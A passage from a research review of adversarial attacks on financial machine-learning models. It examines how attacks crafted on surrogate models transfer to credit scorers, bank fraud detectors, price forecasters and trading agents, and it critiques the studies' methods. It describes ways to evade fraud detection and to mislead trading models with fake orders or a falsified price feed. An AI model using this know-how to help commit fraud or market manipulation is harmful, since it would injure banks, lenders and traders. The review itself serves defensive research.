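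| Random forest | 53.4 | 40.3 | 53.1 | 45.8 | 63.8 | **27.5** | 42.1 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
| XGBoost | 50.7 | 30.3 | 51.1 | 37.0 | 63.8 | 39.2 | **10.3** | 28.8 | 29.7 |
| TabPFNv2 | 47.5 | 24.7 | 50.2 | 30.4 | 65.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 | **9.2** | 22.7 |
| TabICL | 55.5 | 32.9 | 56.1 | 41.5 | 65.0 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 26.0 | **10.1** |

These figures count every bad loan in the test, including those the target model would have missed without the attack. The forest missed 35.4% of unaltered bad loans and 93.5% of those altered to fool VIME, so the attack added 58 percentage points. After the attack, the forest missed at least 90% of the bad loans it had previously caught.

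Surprisingly, attacking the forest directly was much less effective than using inputs crafted on VIME, and the forest still caught 27.5% of the bad loans. A lender that tested its forest only with direct attacks would think it four times as robust as it is against the VIME inputs. The direct attack had to rely on the search alone, which apparently missed many changes that would have worked.

No transferred attack reduced STG's recall below 59.8%, and attacks crafted on STG hardly affected the other models. The attacks crafted on STG also serve as a rough control. They obeyed the same rules and distance limit as the other attacks, yet the forest still detected 55.4% of them, so not every permitted change makes it fail. A proper control would have used random changes of equal size.

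To compare the families, it helps to average the results for each pairing, leaving out STG and the direct attacks:

| Crafted on | Deep networks | Trees | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans | 68% | 66% | 60% |
| Deep networks | 18% | 17% | 19% |
| Trees | 45% | 41% | 32% |
| Foundation models | 42% | 34% | 24% |

Inputs crafted on the deep networks worked about equally well against all three families. Inputs crafted on trees were weaker against every target, even the other tree model. The surrogate the attacker chose therefore mattered more than whether that surrogate belonged to the target's family, although the foundation models were somewhat more vulnerable to inputs crafted on each other than to inputs crafted on trees.

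Trees may make poor surrogates because the search used to attack them rewards small changes. It may therefore settle on applications that barely fool the tree, and such inputs tend not to transfer. This would not explain the foundation models' weak results against deep networks, since foundation models do have gradients. The foundation models also had only 10,000 loans to learn from, while the other models had 915,000.

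Transfer also depends on the dataset. Inputs crafted against the random forest reduced XGBoost's recall from 67.9% to 42.1% on the loan data, but only from 80.4% to 72.3% on the study's hospital data.

### When the attacker has different loans

In these tests, the attacker's surrogate had learned from the lender's own data. Djilani and colleagues relaxed this assumption for the foundation models. The attacker used the same type of model as the lender but gave it a different context, either a random tenth of the lender's context or 10,000 loans newly drawn from the full training set.

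| Attacker's context | TabPFNv2: bad loans caught | TabICL: bad loans caught |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| A tenth of the lender's loans | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| Fresh sample of 10,000 | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| The lender's exact loans | 9.2% | 10.1% |

With the fresh sample, the attack lost nearly half of its effect against TabPFNv2 and more than a third against TabICL, even though the loans came from the same platform and the model was otherwise identical. Results for TabPFNv2 also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The researchers conclude that limited knowledge of the context may be enough for an attack, which is true, but the attack is much weaker.

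Attacks crafted on VIME, a different type of network, worked better against TabPFNv2 than those crafted on a copy of TabPFNv2 with a smaller set of fresh data. TabPFNv2 caught only 9.9% of bad loans under the VIME attacks, compared with 32.6% under the attacks from its copy. The comparison somewhat favours VIME because it learned from the full training set, which was also the source of TabPFNv2's context.

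It is less clear whether a borrower could make these changes. A rule might require the monthly instalment to match the loan's size, interest rate and length. An altered application can obey that rule, but the applicant may still be unable to support a higher stated income with payslips. The researchers argue that CAA comes close to a real attack on these datasets because the numbers describe the application directly, but they acknowledge that they did not study real-world attacks.

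### Adding purchases to a customer's history

Some lenders use models that read a customer's card history as a sequence of purchases. A customer could attack such a model by making a few extra purchases. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, using data from three financial institutions. One of their four tasks was to predict whether a customer would default on consumer credit. Another was to predict whether a customer would leave the bank, and the other two were to predict a customer's age group in two different datasets.

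Each purchase has a merchant category, an amount and a time. The researchers trained the target on 65% of the customers' data and the surrogate on the remaining 35%. The two models used the same features but shared no data. The researchers used GRU and LSTM networks, which read the purchases in order, and CNNs, which look for short patterns anywhere in the sequence.

This version of FGSM must handle merchant categories, which have no in-between values. The network represents each category as a list of numbers. The attack shifts these numbers along the gradient, then picks the real category whose numbers are closest. It can replace past purchases or add new ones at the end, but a customer can only add purchases. A comparison attack draws plausible purchases from a language model trained on card histories and keeps the sample that misleads the surrogate most.

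The table shows how many of the target's predictions changed on the credit-default task, calculated from the published results.

| Attack | Direct attack on GRU | GRU to another GRU | GRU to CNN | CNN to LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace purchases, using the gradient | 98% | 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Add six purchases, using the gradient | 86% | 56% | 50% | 36% |
| Replace purchases, using plausible samples | 21% | 22% | 17% | 16% |
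| Add six purchases, using plausible samples | 20% | 27% | 33% | 35% |

Gradient attacks were much less successful when transferred, even between two models of the same type. Replacing purchases worked in 98% of direct attacks but only 33% of transferred ones. Adding purchases transferred better. Fursov and colleagues suspect this is because networks that process purchases in order give the most weight to the latest ones, whichever network the attacker used to choose them. That would not explain the 50% success rate against the CNN, which they describe as insensitive to position.

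The plausible samples come close to being the missing control for random changes. Their success hardly depended on the surrogate, and they worked less well as a direct attack than as a transferred one, which suggests that much of their effect came from adding ordinary purchases of any kind. Against the LSTM, purchases chosen with the gradient did barely better than these samples (36% versus 35%). On this task, there is little sign that the design of the attack transferred from the CNN to the LSTM, although it did transfer from the GRU to the other two targets.

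On the other tasks, attacks between different architectures gave mixed results. In the second age dataset, adding four purchases changed 81% of predictions when both models were GRUs, but only 20% when the attacker used a CNN against an LSTM. In the first age dataset, the attack changed more predictions across architectures (70% from CNN to LSTM and 98% from GRU to CNN) than between GRUs (53%). The target models also differ across these comparisons, so the figures don't isolate the effect of mismatched architectures.

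The study's numbers are harder to use because its main measure, called accuracy after the attack, counts predictions that stayed the same, whether right or wrong. Changing a wrong answer to the right one therefore counts as a success for the attacker. Because changes in either direction count, the figures also don't show how many likely defaulters the attacks made look like good borrowers. The study claims that changing at most two purchases on average fools a model at least 80% of the time. Its results support this for some attacks on the two age datasets, but not for credit default or for customers leaving.

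The attack would at least be cheap. In a test on the first age dataset, raising the limit on the added purchase from 300 to 100,000 made no consistent difference, because the model relied mainly on the merchant category.

### Getting transfers past a bank's detector

The oldest of the four experiments is also the closest to a real fraud. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues simulated a thief who has taken over online bank accounts and wants to send money to a new recipient. They had two sets of genuine transfers from one banking group, about 549,000 from 2012 and 2013 and 471,000 from late 2014 and early 2015. They had no real frauds, so they created synthetic ones with the help of domain experts.

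Their attack never alters features directly, so it avoids impossible feature values. The thief controls the amount and time of each transfer. For a fixed amount, the attack lists promising times based on the victim's past activity, such as just after an earlier transfer drops out of the one-hour or seven-day totals. It then calculates the aggregated features each candidate would produce and runs them through a surrogate random forest. The thief sends only the transfers that the surrogate accepts. Paladini, Monti and colleagues later extended this method to poisoning, where accepted frauds end up in the bank's training data (*Fraud Detection Under Siege*, 2023).

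Carminati and colleagues compared thieves with three levels of knowledge about the target. The black-box thief had the older dataset, a different set of features from the target's and one month of the victim's transfers. The grey-box thief knew the target's features but had only the old data. The white-box thief had full knowledge of the target. In a variant of the black-box setting, the thief had the target's training data but not its features.

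Each bank detector flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers. The next table shows the black-box results for 20 planned transfers of €2,500 per victim and for five of €15,000. The evasion rate is the share of surrogate-accepted transfers that also got past the detector. The first column shows how many ordinary synthetic frauds each detector missed in validation.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Evasion rate, €2,500 | Evasion rate, €15,000 | Victims with a fraud detected, €2,500 | Victims with a fraud detected, €15,000 |
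|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 62% | 93% | 68% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 88% | 44% | 22% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80% | 87% | 69% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 5% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54% | 84% | 100% | 36% |
| Banksealer | 88.5% | 95% | 75% | 6% | 26% |

The active-learning detector combines a random forest with a network that flags unusual transfers, and it learns from analysts' feedback. Banksealer is the system the bank was using at the time.

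Banksealer already missed 88.5% of ordinary frauds (first column), so a 95% evasion rate is hardly evidence of transfer, and with the larger amounts the attack did worse than that. The perfect score against logistic regression is also inflated, because that detector already missed more than half of ordinary frauds. The random forest gives much better evidence. It missed fewer than 4% of ordinary frauds but over 60% of those the surrogate had approved, even though the two models used different data and features. The comparison is still imperfect because the ordinary frauds had different amounts and timings. None of the settings sends the same amounts at random times, which would show how much the surrogate contributed.

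The evasion rate also leaves out the transfers that the surrogate rejected. The surrogate accepted 58.5% of the €2,500 transfers, so the rate over all attempts against the random forest would be about 37%. The reported loss of €650,507 implies an even lower rate of 16%, or about 260 successful transfers out of 1,600. Perhaps the researchers stopped counting a victim's losses once the bank had detected the attack. That would explain why the two calculations nearly agree for logistic regression, which rarely detected anything.

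Partial knowledge made little difference to the thief's success against the random forest. With the target's training data, the evasion rate for €2,500 transfers fell slightly, from 63% to 57%. With knowledge of the features, the rate for €10,000 transfers was 52%, compared with 60% in the black-box setting. The grey-box thief did better against the active-learning detector, reaching 90%. Only full knowledge guaranteed success, because the white-box thief could try each transfer on an exact copy of the detector and send only those that passed.

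This seems to conflict with the Lending Club result, where having the lender's exact data made the attack far stronger. The results may differ because CAA searches for any weakness in the surrogate, including quirks that come from its training data. The thief in the bank study can only choose from a short list of amounts and times, which leaves far less room to exploit such quirks.

### What the surrogates and targets had in common

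| Study | Data | Features | Could the attacker make the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Foe for Fraud* | Same training set | Same | Probably not: it shifts confidential components |
| Djilani and colleagues | Same training set, with fresh samples in one test | Same | Partly: it obeys the rules, but applicants may have to prove their figures |
| Fursov and colleagues | Separate samples from one institution | Same | Yes, when it adds purchases |
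| Carminati and colleagues | Same banking group, mostly from different years | Different in the black-box settings | Yes, with access to the account and its history |

No study here tests an attack built on one institution's data against a model trained on another's. Even the bank study, which goes furthest, uses two datasets from the same banking group. A thief with a leaked dataset from a different bank would face different customers, different features and probably different rules all at once. These experiments give some idea of how much differences in customers and features reduce an attack's success, but only within one institution.

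The card and bank studies are the easiest to compare because both measure transfer as a share of the attacks that succeeded on the surrogate. With the same data and features, 94% of the attacks on a random forest transferred. With different data and features, and changes that a thief could make, about 60% did. A lower rate is expected in the second case, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to any single cause. The later work adds much more detail on pairs of models, and the Lending Club study shows that the transfer rate varies greatly with the surrogate. But the two 2025 studies are less realistic than the 2020 one about what an attacker can know and change.

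### Does mixing model types protect a bank?

*Foe for Fraud* warns that transfer can expose all of an organisation's models, even if it runs several. Its results support this for the logistic regression and the forest. If a bank raised an alert whenever either model flagged a payment, the forest would catch only two of the 36 frauds that the logistic regression missed.

Mixing model types can give some protection. In the Lending Club results, inputs crafted on XGBoost reduced its recall to 10.3%, but a random forest still caught 39.2% of the same loans and TabTransformer caught 51.1%. A lender that used either as a second check would have stopped many of them. The protection largely disappears if the attacker picks a better surrogate. Inputs crafted on VIME reduced the recall of every model except STG to 14.1% or less. An attacker doesn't know in advance which surrogate will work best, but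 can train several and test the inputs from each on the others.

Even with STG, which looks like the best argument for mixing models, a lender gains from having a robust model and hardly at all from having two different ones. STG alone catches 62% of the bad loans altered to fool VIME, and a lender that rejected every loan flagged by either model would catch at least that share. STG learns to rely on as few features as possible, and perhaps the ones it kept are hard for an applicant to change, though Djilani and colleagues did not test this. Rejecting loans flagged by either model would also turn away more good customers, because about two-thirds of the loans that each model flags would have been repaid.

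A second model can be more useful against fraud than these single-decision figures suggest, because thieves usually send several payments. In the bank study, 63% of the accepted €2,500 transfers evaded the random forest, but it still caught at least one transfer for 93% of the victims. An imperfect detector therefore has several chances to stop a thief, provided that the bank blocks the account after the first alert. Lenders don't get this benefit because loan applicants usually face only one decision.

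All these estimates assume that the attacker crafts each input against one model. An attacker who knew that a bank used two models could look for inputs that fool surrogates of both, but none of the four studies tested this against a combination that included STG.

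## Do attacks carry over between trading models, and to prices not yet seen?

In the two main experiments on price forecasts, attacks crafted on one model also fooled others, and changes prepared in advance worked on later prices. Success rates for transferred attacks range from 12% to 95%, partly because the researchers counted success differently. In both experiments, the model used to craft the attack had the same inputs and training data as the target, and nobody retrained the target before the attack. There is less evidence for trading agents, which predict where the price is going and also decide when to buy and sell.

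### Why a trading attack has to be ready in advance

An attacker targeting a trading model has no fixed input to work on, because prices move before the attack can be calculated, whereas a loan applicant can adjust one application for weeks before sending it.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, ran an ordinary gradient attack on one-minute stretches of market data. The attack uses the whole minute, so it can place an order in the fifth second in response to something that happens in the fiftieth. The researchers used it to measure how fragile the models were, but did not consider it a real threat.

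FGSM raises a model's error, but the error of a price forecast depends on a future price that the attacker doesn't know. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by having the attacker choose a forecast in advance, such as "the price will rise". The attacker then looks for a single change, called a targeted universal perturbation, that produces this forecast for almost any recent prices. The attacker computes the change from past prices and adds it to live ones, so every use is a kind of transfer from old inputs to new ones.

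Unlike a linear model's, a neural network's gradient varies in direction from input to input, so the attacker needs a compromise that works on many of them. Nehemya and colleagues find one as follows:

1. Collect past price windows, half of them followed by a rise and half by a fall, and start with a perturbation v of zero.
2. Add v to a batch of windows and count how many the model now forecasts as rises.
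3. If the share is below the goal, use gradient steps to find the smallest extra change r that reaches the goal on this batch.
4. Replace v with v + r. If the result is longer than the limit e, shrink it to length e.
5. Move to the next batch. Stop when v reaches the goal on all the windows together, or give up after a set number of rounds.

Suppose the limit is 4 and v + r is (3, 4), which has length 5. Step 4 shrinks it to (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4 and the same direction. The smaller change may no longer reach the goal on that batch, so the procedure usually needs several rounds. The even mix of rises and falls is meant to stop v from changing the forecast for windows that already give the desired one.

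The researchers measure success with the targeted fooling rate:

targeted fooling rate = windows forecast as the target answer under attack / all windows

This rate includes windows that the model would have forecast as rises even without the attack, which greatly changes how the results should be interpreted.

### Fake orders in Ford's order book

Goldblum and colleagues studied an attacker who can only trade. An exchange's order book lists unfilled limit orders, which are offers to buy at or below a stated price or to sell at or above one. Everyone who uses the data sees the same book, so an attacker can change the input to a rival's model by placing orders.

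The researchers used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, recorded every hundredth of a second during the first hour of trading. For each stock, they trained on 16 days and tested on the last four days of the same month. They reduced each snapshot of the book to one number, an average of the ten best buying prices and ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares on offer at each:

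size-weighted average = sum of (price × shares) / total shares

If the order book holds orders to buy 1,000 shares at $9.00 and sell 1,000 at $9.01, the average price per share is $9.005. A fake order to sell another 500 shares at $9.01 raises it to $9.006. The models used 6,000 such averages, covering one minute, to forecast whether the price ten seconds later would be up, down or roughly unchanged.

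The researchers built a simple market simulation to work out the effect of a fake order. It adds the order to the recorded book and leaves it there until a real trade takes place at that price, then treats the order as filled. Gradients can pass through the simulation, so the attack can calculate how an order placed now will change every later snapshot. The other traders' orders stay as recorded, so nobody in the simulation reacts to the fake ones.

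The researchers capped the capital for each direct attack at $100,000, measured as the total value of all orders placed. The actual cost, meaning the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute, averaged less than a dollar before transaction fees. Few orders were filled in so short a time, and prices rose about as often as they fell.

The table shows the effect of direct attacks on a linear model, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP, a fully connected network) and an LSTM. The random orders had a budget of more than $2 million.

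| Stock | Model | Accuracy without attack | Change with random orders (points) | Change with designed orders (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 |
| Ford | MLP | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | −1.4 | −16.9 |
| General Electric | MLP | 36.9% | −3.2 | −27.0 |
| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | −2.6 | −15.1 |
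| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 |
| Nvidia | MLP | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 |

With three possible answers, random guessing is right 33.3% of the time, so these models were barely better than chance. The researchers note that profitable forecasting models often beat simple baselines by only a few points, and that they chose theirs as a testbed, not to compete with trading firms' models. But when a model is already wrong about 64% of the time, making it wrong more often matters less than controlling the direction of its errors. An attacker who can make the model forecast a fall at a chosen time can trade on that.

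Nvidia was much harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180, compared with about $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much. Because the attacker can add only whole shares, they couldn't adjust the average finely enough for a cheap attack to work.

### Transfer between the order-book models

The universal attack does not rely on the unrealistic assumptions. The researchers computed one sequence of orders using only the training days, then applied it to the test days. They described each order by its distance from the best price, so the same sequence fits an order book at any price level. The next table shows the results for Ford, with fake orders making up about 1% of the shares on the book.

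| Target | Crafted on the linear model | Crafted on the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| MLP | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

These percentages are out of all inputs that the target had classified correctly and whose correct answer was not the one the attacker wanted, whether or not the attack fooled the surrogate.

Both attacks worked better on the LSTM than on the model that produced them. The attack crafted on the linear model fooled that model only 9.5% of the time, so the target's fragility seems to matter more here than its similarity to the surrogate. The LSTM had looked fairly robust against direct attacks. Goldblum and colleagues suspect gradient masking, in which a model's gradient is a poor guide for attacks even though the model is easy to fool. A firm that tested its LSTM only with direct attacks would overestimate its robustness, much like the lender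 with a random forest in the Lending Club experiment.

The 40% success rate covers only inputs that the LSTM classified correctly and that were outside the attacker's chosen class, so the effect on all forecasts is smaller. The LSTM was right about 36% of the time. If its correct answers were spread evenly over the three classes, about a quarter of all inputs met both conditions, and the attack turned about 10% of all forecasts from right to the attacker's chosen wrong answer. The attack may also have changed some forecasts from one wrong answer to another, which this measure ignores. The study doesn't report how often the model gives the chosen answer with and without the attack, which an attacker would want to know.

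The sample was also fairly small. One of the tests had 341 correctly classified inputs, so a rate of 36% has a margin of error of about five points either way. The transfer table has no control with random orders. The closest substitute is the earlier test, in which random orders reduced the LSTM's correct forecasts for Ford by only about 2%, although that figure is net of any errors the orders happened to correct.

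The attack appears to have transferred, but the models had trained on the same 16 days of data for the same stock, reduced to the same average. The fake orders would take a quite different form in the input of a rival model that used the raw order book, with prices and sizes separate.

### Spoofing

The attack resembles spoofing, an old form of manipulation in which a trader places orders to fake supply or demand, often intending to cancel them before they are filled. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in the United States. Goldblum and colleagues found that one of their direct attacks had concentrated its orders at the edges of the visible book, far from the best prices, as a spoofer might, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

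To make the models forecast a fall, the universal attack placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. The researchers first describe this as imitating downward momentum, but later suggest that it makes the models expect prices to return to their average. The later explanation fits the arithmetic better. Sell orders sit at higher prices than buy orders, so ending the minute with them leaves the size-weighted average price high. A model that had learned to expect high prices to fall back would then forecast a fall.

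*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) is about detecting spoofing. It uses a network to predict the distribution of the next price move from the flow of orders, then varies the size and position of one large order. The effect shrinks quickly as the order moves away from the best price, but an order deep in the book can still have a significant effect for a short time. This gives some support to the idea that orders far from the best price can mislead a model cheaply. The study also works out when spoofing would pay, by comparing a manipulator's expected cost of spoofing with the cost of doing nothing. Goldblum and colleagues make no such calculation for their attack, and their fake orders stay in the book until a trade fills them, whereas a spoofer would try to cancel them first.

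### A falsified price feed

Nehemya and colleagues gave their attacker much more power. The attacker alters prices on their way from the broker to the trader's model, rather than influencing them by trading. The attacker could be a dishonest broker, someone who has broken into the broker's systems, or someone who intercepts the data going to one trader. The market itself doesn't change, and only those who receive the altered feed see the false prices.

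The data cover S&P 500 stocks, minute by minute, from 11 September 2017 to 16 February 2018. Each input is a 25-minute window, which the researchers split into five-minute blocks and turned into 17 features. Fifteen describe recent returns, volatility and trends, and the other two give the minute and the hour. Three networks (a fully connected one, a CNN and an LSTM-based one) forecast whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Their accuracy on the test data was 66% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

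The researchers trained the models on data up to 1 January 2018. They used 120 windows from the next three days to craft the perturbations, each designed to make the models forecast a rise. They tested these on the six weeks from 5 January to 15 February, using 100 windows followed by a rise and 100 followed by a fall for each week. The average targeted fooling rate across five stocks was above 92%.

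They give the size of the perturbation as 0.02% of the share price, though the dollar figures in their comparison of 15 stocks work out at 0.024% to 0.028%:

| Stocks | Average price | Average perturbation | "Rise" forecasts under attack | Forecasts changed by the attack | Forecasts changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priced | $1,100 | $0.27 | 91.4% | 41.4% | 15.6% |
| Medium-priced | $545 | $0.15 | 89.6% | 39.6% | 16.0% |
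| Low-priced | $141 | $0.04 | 93.9% | 43.9% | 18.1% |

The researchers define the last two columns as the share of inputs misclassified. That can't be right, because the models already misclassified about a third of unaltered windows, which is twice the figure given for random noise. The columns make sense as the share of forecasts that changed.

Read this way, the figures show how much of the 92% is due to the attack. In each row, the share of "rise" forecasts exceeds the share of changed forecasts by almost exactly 50 points. One would expect this if the models already forecast a rise for half of the windows and the attack almost never turned a rise into a fall. In that case, the attacker needed to change only the other half, and succeeded with 79% to 88% of them. Random noise of the same size changed forecasts about equally in both directions, so the share of "rise" forecasts moved by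 no more than two points. The attack is therefore far better than noise at producing "rise" forecasts, even if its headline rate starts from about 50% rather than zero.

### Transfer between three networks

For IBM and Apple, Nehemya and colleagues crafted a perturbation on each network and tried it on the other two. The table shows the targeted fooling rate, again over all windows.

| Crafted on | Tested on | IBM | Apple |
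|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | CNN | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Fully connected | LSTM-based | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| CNN | Fully connected | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| CNN | LSTM-based | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| LSTM-based | Fully connected | 94.3% | 94.0% |
| LSTM-based | CNN | 95.0% | 94.6% |

If half the unaltered forecasts were for a rise here too, the transferred attacks changed 86% to 90% of the remaining forecasts. That is about as effective as the direct attacks on low-priced stocks, which include IBM and Apple.

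The researchers call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture. But all three networks were trained on the same data and used the same 17 features, computed by shared code. The researchers think this overlap explains the high rates, and they warn that popular open-source trading software could spread the same weakness. That is plausible for amateur traders but less so for firms that build their own features.

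Later work on images supports this caution. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers who test universal attacks often give the attacker the target's training data or number of classes, which inflates the measured transfer. In both trading experiments, the surrogate had the target's data and classes.

Nehemya and colleagues crafted a separate perturbation for each stock and didn't test whether the one for IBM would work on Apple. They also drew their test windows separately, whereas in a live attack, a model that forecasts every minute would see each price in 25 successive windows, first as the newest entry and finally as the oldest. The perturbation has to vary from minute to minute, because adding the same amount to every price would leave the returns and trends almost unchanged. A price altered to suit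 one window would therefore have the wrong alteration for the next, unless the model downloads the whole window again each time. The attack might still work at longer intervals, or with a pattern designed for overlapping windows, but they tested neither.

### Six later weeks

The weekly tests also show whether an attack persists when the same recipe is applied to new inputs. Nehemya and colleagues expected the attack to weaken with time, and it mostly did. They plot the weekly rates but don't give the figures. The rate was highest in the early weeks and declined gradually, except that it was lower in the fifth week (2 to 8 February 2018) than in the sixth.

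Share prices fell sharply several times that week. The researchers suggest that this made it harder to push a forecast towards "rise", because a window that shows a steep drop gives the model strong evidence for a fall. The test set contained as many rises as falls, but these were the price moves after each window, not inside it.

Another possible explanation is that a fixed change of 0.02% is small compared with ordinary movements when prices swing widely. If so, a perturbation aimed at "fall" could have failed too. Testing one could have distinguished the two explanations, but the researchers only tested perturbations aimed at "rise". In either case, age alone can't explain the poor result in the fifth week, because results recovered in the sixth. An attacker would need to consider market conditions on the day at least as much as the perturbation's age.

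The experiment shows that a perturbation can remain effective through six weeks of new prices, including a market shock. The models did not change during that time, so the experiment did not test whether a perturbation remains effective after retraining. Goldblum and colleagues also tested without retraining, over a gap of at most four trading days.

### Detectors and retraining on the attack

Nehemya and colleagues then tried to defend the models, giving the defender unrealistically good information. The defender knew the exact perturbation, the data used to create it and the share of windows it affected. The attacker could not adapt to the defense.

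The researchers trained two detectors on data in which 10% of the windows carried the perturbation. One compared each window with its nearest neighbours in the training data and failed to find the altered ones. The other, a neural network, found more of them but raised so many false alarms that they judged it unreliable. Both detectors got worse over the six weeks, so a trader would have to keep replacing them. Detectors also take time to run, a serious drawback for a firm that trades in fractions of a second.

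Adversarial training worked a little better but reduced accuracy on unaltered prices. When altered windows made up 40% of the retraining data, the targeted fooling rate fell from above 90% to about 70%, while accuracy on unaltered prices fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Since the fooling rate would be about 50% without an attack, the defence removed roughly half of the attack's effect and roughly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

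The defence did surprisingly poorly against a single perturbation that the model had seen many times. Perhaps the perturbation resembles the small price patterns that precede a rise, so a model can't learn to ignore it without also ignoring those patterns. This would fit Ilyas and colleagues' view that attacks exploit useful but fragile patterns in the data, though the trading experiment wasn't designed to test it.

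The researchers' simplest suggestion is to buy prices from several brokers and discard any that disagree. This can expose a falsified feed because the true prices are still available elsewhere. However, the extra feeds cost money, and genuine feeds can also disagree because of errors and timing. The method would not stop the attacker described by Goldblum and colleagues, whose fake orders are placed in the actual order book and reach every trader.

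### From wrong forecasts to lost money

Neither experiment measured trading losses. A forecast is only one input to a trade, and a firm's rules on risk and transaction costs may stop it from acting on a bad forecast. Zeng and colleagues report that Gallagher and colleagues simulated trading on attacked forecasts of daily stock prices, and that losses reached about $200,000 under moderate perturbations. The attack targeted known models directly, so this result doesn't show what a transferred attack would cost.

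Newer work has also looked at the slope of a forecast, as well as its direction. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) attacked N-HiTS, a neural network that forecasts a whole series of future prices, and could double the slope of its forecast for a stock. That could matter to a trader who buys more when the model forecasts a steeper rise. Luszczynski also proposes malware that would insert the attack into the software library that runs the model. An attacker with that access hardly needs a perturbation that transfers between models, because they can reach the target model directly.

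### Trading agents and their imitated copies

Some trading systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An attacker who can't see inside such an agent could watch what it does in different market conditions and train a surrogate to make the same choices. Because this surrogate learns from the target's own decisions, it should reproduce more of the target's peculiarities than one trained only on prices.

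In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020) describe this threat but don't test it. They cite earlier work as evidence that imitation is feasible, but leave the imitation of trading agents to future research. Their own attacker has full knowledge of the target, so their results are about direct attacks.

The attacks targeted two agents that use deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each possible action. The simpler agent traded one share at a time on minute-by-minute Russian stock prices from 2015 and 2016. The other came from TensorTrade, an open-source framework, and chose among 181 possible actions using hourly data from 2020. The attacker could change only the latest entry in the agent's recent price history.

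FGSM attacks at every step changed 66% of the simpler agent's 31,779 decisions. Attacks at a random 1% of steps succeeded in 280 of 286 attempts, or 98%. The researchers don't explain the difference, but altered entries stay in the agent's history for the next few steps, which may interfere with later attacks.

The TensorTrade agent's decisions were much harder to change. FGSM changed only six of 242, though this test was stricter because it counted only changes to a different type of action, such as selling instead of buying. The agent's reward still fell, which suggests that a few well-timed errors can do real damage and that the share of decisions changed is a poor measure of the harm.

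Some of the altered inputs could not have come from real prices. In one printed example, the attack raises the latest hourly gain from 0.14% to about 2.3% but lowers two indicators that track recent price gains, which a higher closing price should have raised. The mismatch arises because the attack changed each feature separately. An agent that recomputed its indicators from the prices would not receive this input.

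Faghan and colleagues also delayed each agent's latest data by one time step. The delay hurt both agents and required no knowledge of either, so this attack doesn't depend on transfer between models. An attacker who can slow down a data feed may have little reason to build a surrogate model.

A later version of the paper with the same title, by Piazza, Faghan and colleagues, adds an attack based on imitating the agent's policy. Zeng and colleagues cite this attack as a case of transfer. It is the most relevant experiment on agents, but it used the same kind of simple test agents. A real attacker would also first have to find out which orders belong to the target, and orders on a public exchange generally don't reveal who placed them.

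### An attacker who trades in the same market

In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) tested an attacker that acts only by trading. They used ABIDES, a market simulator in which many artificial traders respond to each other's orders. The attacker was itself a reinforcement-learning agent, rewarded for changing the victim's decisions and for preserving its own money.

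The three victims were a baseline agent, an ensemble that picks the best of three learning algorithms, and an agent from an industrial partner. The researchers ran each simulated trading day twice, once with the attacker and once without. The table shows results averaged over three market set-ups of 50 days each.

| Victim | Fall in the victim's returns | Attacker's own loss | Share of the victim's losses from trades with the attacker |
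|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88% | 17% | 16% |
| Ensemble | 74% | 26% | 15% |
| Industrial | 67% | 40% | 12% |

The last column suggests that the attacker did most of its damage by changing the order book rather than by winning trades against the victim. The experiment had no control in which an extra trader placed random orders with the same budget, so the added trading alone could have caused some of the damage.

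The researchers conclude that the attacker spent far less than the victims lost, but the two columns don't support this because they appear to measure different things. The victim's figure is a share of the profit it would have made that day, while the researchers describe the attacker's loss as a share of its starting budget, which was equal to the victim's. If the industrial agent would have earned 1% on its capital, it lost about 0.7% of that capital, while the attacker lost 40% of an equal budget. Such an attack would make sense only for someone with another way to profit from the victim's mistakes.

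The attacker also needed more information than a market provides. Its training reward depended on how much the victim's action probabilities changed, which are internal to the victim's model. The method is therefore hard to use against a model the attacker can't inspect, unless the attacker can train on a copy and then transfer the attack.

Ataiefard and Hemmati trained a separate attacker for each of three victims but did not test any attacker on the other two victims, although they had everything they needed to do so. Such a test would have been more informative than another direct attack, because the victims differed in design and the market would have responded to the attacker's orders, unlike the recorded order books that Goldblum and colleagues used.

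## Do attacks on text carry over between financial language models?

The same altered headline or false report often misleads several financial language models, although its success rate can range from below 10% on one model to 99% on another. Most of the evidence for this comes from text that was not tailored to a particular model. There is very little evidence on whether text that attackers tailored to one model also misleads others.

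### From a headline to a trade

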